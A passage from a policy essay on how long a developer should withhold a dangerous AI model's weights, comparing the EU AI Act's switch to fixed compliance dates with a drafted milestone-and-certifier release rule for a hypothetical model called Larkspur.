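If defenses are slow, taking two years on average (μ = 0.5), 61 percent of uncapped waits last more than a year. In 37 percent of all cases, the developer would still be withholding the weights after a year even though attackers already had a substitute. The same certifier would also be much less reliable. With φ at 1, two-thirds of its certificates would be false, because it would have much more time to make a mistake before the defense was finished.

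### Why the EU chose fixed dates

The European Union recently had to choose between a date and a condition in a different setting. Its AI Act imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight on companies that supply "high-risk" AI, like systems that screen job applicants. Many of these duties would have applied from August 2, 2026. But the technical standards that would help companies comply were late, and so were some of the national authorities meant to enforce the law.

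The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) tied the duties to the standards. The Commission would have to decide that standards or other support, such as official guidelines, were available. The duties would apply six months after that decision to systems for listed uses such as hiring, and twelve months after it to AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Even without a decision, the duties would apply automatically by December 2, 2027 to the first group and by August 2, 2028 to the second.

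Groups disagreed about whether the start of the duties should depend on standards being ready. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that the small-business association SME United wanted to keep this link, because its members needed standards and guidance to rely on before the duties began. Two telecommunications groups wanted a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, preferred fixed dates, as did the national governments in the Council. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* describes the Commission's version as a moving target for businesses, since the Commission could decide early that the tools were ready and start the countdown.

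The European Union's 2026 law kept the two final dates but dropped the link to support measures. The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* gives predictability and legal certainty as the reasons for fixed dates. The law's preamble adds the aim of avoiding further delays. It also directs the Commission to have the support measures ready in time, but the duties begin even if they are not ready.

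Larkspur's drafter can learn from this case, though it is weaker evidence for fixed dates than it may seem. The European Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, saying it had no options it could meaningfully compare, so the outcome shows only what legislators preferred, not which design works better. The choice also ruled out an earlier start for the duties for hiring systems. If the standards had been ready in December 2026, those duties could have begun in June 2027, six months earlier than they now will.

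The stakes also differed. If the EU's duties begin too early, companies spend money they might have saved, but legislators can still postpone or soften the rules. Nobody can take back weights once they are released, so predictability should count for less in Larkspur's case.

The EU's original date was also fixed, but it was postponed because the standards were not ready. The amendment postponing it entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). That was eight months after the Commission proposed it and six days before the original deadline. Even with a fixed date, legislators had to judge readiness, and they had to do it in a hurry. Larkspur's rule should state in advance who may change the date, on what grounds and by when.

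### A model rule for Larkspur

The rule below combines a minimum wait, milestones and a maximum wait after which a decision is required. Three attached schedules would contain the detailed conditions for software, DNA screening and email. The periods are again invented.

> 1. **Clock.** The Starting Date is the first day that every defender on the published Defender List has full use of Larkspur. On that day the Developer shall publish a cryptographic hash of the weights. Days on which a listed defender has lost access do not count toward any period in this rule.
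> 2. **Minimum wait.** The Developer shall not release the weights to the public during the first six months unless the Certifier permits it under clause 7.
> 3. **Milestones.** After six months, the Developer may release the weights once the Certifier declares that the conditions in Schedules A (installed software fixes), B (DNA synthesis screening) and C (email detectors) all hold.
> 4. **Evidence.** The Certifier shall rely only on tests completed within the previous 90 days by randomly chosen independent inspectors. Pledges, budgets and patches that operators have not installed do not count. The Certifier shall publish overall coverage every month.
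> 5. **Certifier.** The national AI institute is the Certifier. Anyone may apply for a declaration, and the Certifier shall answer each complete application with written reasons within 60 days.
> 6. **Cap.** If the Certifier has made no declaration within twelve months, it shall decide within a further 30 days either to permit release or extend the wait by up to six months. It may extend the wait only if it names a group of attackers whom withholding the weights still delays, and explains why delaying them outweighs the harm to defenders who lack the weights. It shall decide again in the same way at the end of each extension.
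> 7. **Reopening events.** The Certifier shall review the wait within 30 days if anyone publishes the weights of a comparable model, at home or abroad; if someone steals or leaks the Larkspur weights; if testers discover a serious danger that the schedules do not cover; or if a certified defense fails before release. After the review it may permit release, drop or add a condition, or suspend a declaration. A model published by the Developer, or by anyone to whom the Developer gave the Larkspur weights, is not a comparable model.
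> 8. **Missed deadlines.** If the Certifier misses a deadline, the weights stay private and a named appeals body shall decide within 30 days.

The table shows when the weights could be released under this rule and under the two simple ones, if the Starting Date is March 1, 2027 and the certifier acts without delay.

| What happens | Twelve-month delay | Milestones alone | Model rule |
|---|---|---|---|
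| All defenses are in place on July 1, 2027 | March 1, 2028 | July 1, 2027 | September 1, 2027 |
| All defenses are in place on December 1, 2027 | March 1, 2028 | December 1, 2027 | December 1, 2027 |
| A foreign company publishes a full substitute on October 1, 2027, before the defenses are ready | March 1, 2028 | When the defenses are ready | Decision by October 31, 2027 |
| By March 1, 2028 there is no substitute and the defenses are not ready | March 1, 2028 | Perhaps never | Decision by March 31, 2028 |

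If everyone finishes early, the model rule delays release two months longer than milestones alone would. The extra wait is reasonable protection against a hasty certificate, particularly because nobody has certified this kind of defense before.

A foreign model may match only some of Larkspur's abilities. Suppose a company abroad publishes one in October 2027 that is just as good at hacking but much worse at virology. Withholding Larkspur then does little to protect hospital computers but may still keep its virology advice from attackers. The certifier could drop the software and email conditions under clause 7 and keep the one on DNA screening.

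The definition of "comparable" should also account for hardware. If the foreign model needs 64 specialized chips and Larkspur runs on one, a well-funded group has a substitute but a lone criminal may not. The certifier should record which attackers can run the new model before deciding that withholding Larkspur no longer delays them.

Clause 8 keeps the weights private when officials fail to act, because a late release is easier to correct than an early one. This default favors a developer that would rather keep selling subscriptions, and it could turn inaction into a ban if the appeals body were slow too. A drafter more worried about such a ban could let the developer publish after a second missed deadline, at least for a model that can't help anyone make a biological weapon.

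### When no defense is in sight

Some of Larkspur's dangers may have no practical defense. Suppose that in January 2028 testers find that the model can guide a novice in altering a virus that laboratories already keep, so that the novice need not order any DNA. Screening DNA orders would not stop this, and vaccines would take years. The developer could satisfy every schedule in the model rule and still publish something very dangerous. If the certifier added a condition that nobody could meet, the milestone would amount to a ban on release.

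One answer is to withhold the weights and say so openly. Under the window formula, a waiting period has almost no value here because defenders have almost no chance of finishing. But the formula leaves out that withholding can also postpone attacks. If attackers need 12.6 months on average to find a substitute, there is a 39 percent chance that they still won't have one after a year.

The opposite answer is to publish because withholding no longer delays anyone. That is the case if a rival's public model already gives the same advice to the same people. Commey derives a test for the case where a hostile state already has a substitute. Release is then better for society if:

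> Defenders' yearly gain + other yearly benefits − added yearly misuse > ρ × one-time loss

The one-time loss is the expected harm from being unable to recall the weights. The discount rate ρ (rho), which is 0.35 in Commey's baseline, converts it into a yearly amount. As an invented example, suppose that publishing Larkspur would save defenders $40 million a year and bring $10 million in other benefits, and that the one-time loss is $60 million, or $21 million a year at that rate.

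If the substitute is public, opportunistic attackers can mostly use it already, so Larkspur might add only $15 million a year in harm from misuse. The left side is then $35 million, and the developer should publish. If only the hostile state has the substitute, opportunistic attackers would gain far more from Larkspur, perhaps enough to cause $45 million a year in harm. The left side falls to $5 million, and the developer should withhold. The test is least reliable for an engineered pandemic, because the one-time loss could be enormous and nobody can estimate it well.

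For a danger with no defense in sight, a drafter could replace clauses 2, 3 and 6 with this one:

> The Developer shall not release the Larkspur weights publicly while the Certifier finds that no available defense would substantially reduce the harm the weights make possible. The Certifier shall review this finding every six months and publish its reasons. It shall permit release if a practical defense is in place, or if every kind of attacker named in its last review can already obtain and run a model that gives them the same capability.

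The clause has no date because a date would not speed anything up. During the wait, the developer should keep offering the hosted model but restrict its virology advice to vetted researchers. It could also train a version without the dangerous biology data, much as Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro. If testers could not restore the ability by fine-tuning, the developer could publish that version under the ordinary rule.

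Whether to withhold or release a model may depend mainly on when the decision is made. If a substitute takes 12.6 months to appear on average, the chance that attackers still lack one falls from 39 percent after one year to 6 percent after three. Marks would have the developer wait until a defense is ready, however long that takes, while Toner expects any capability to spread within a few years. A certifier that reviewed the facts every six months could follow Marks at first, then permit release once the capability had spread as Toner predicts.
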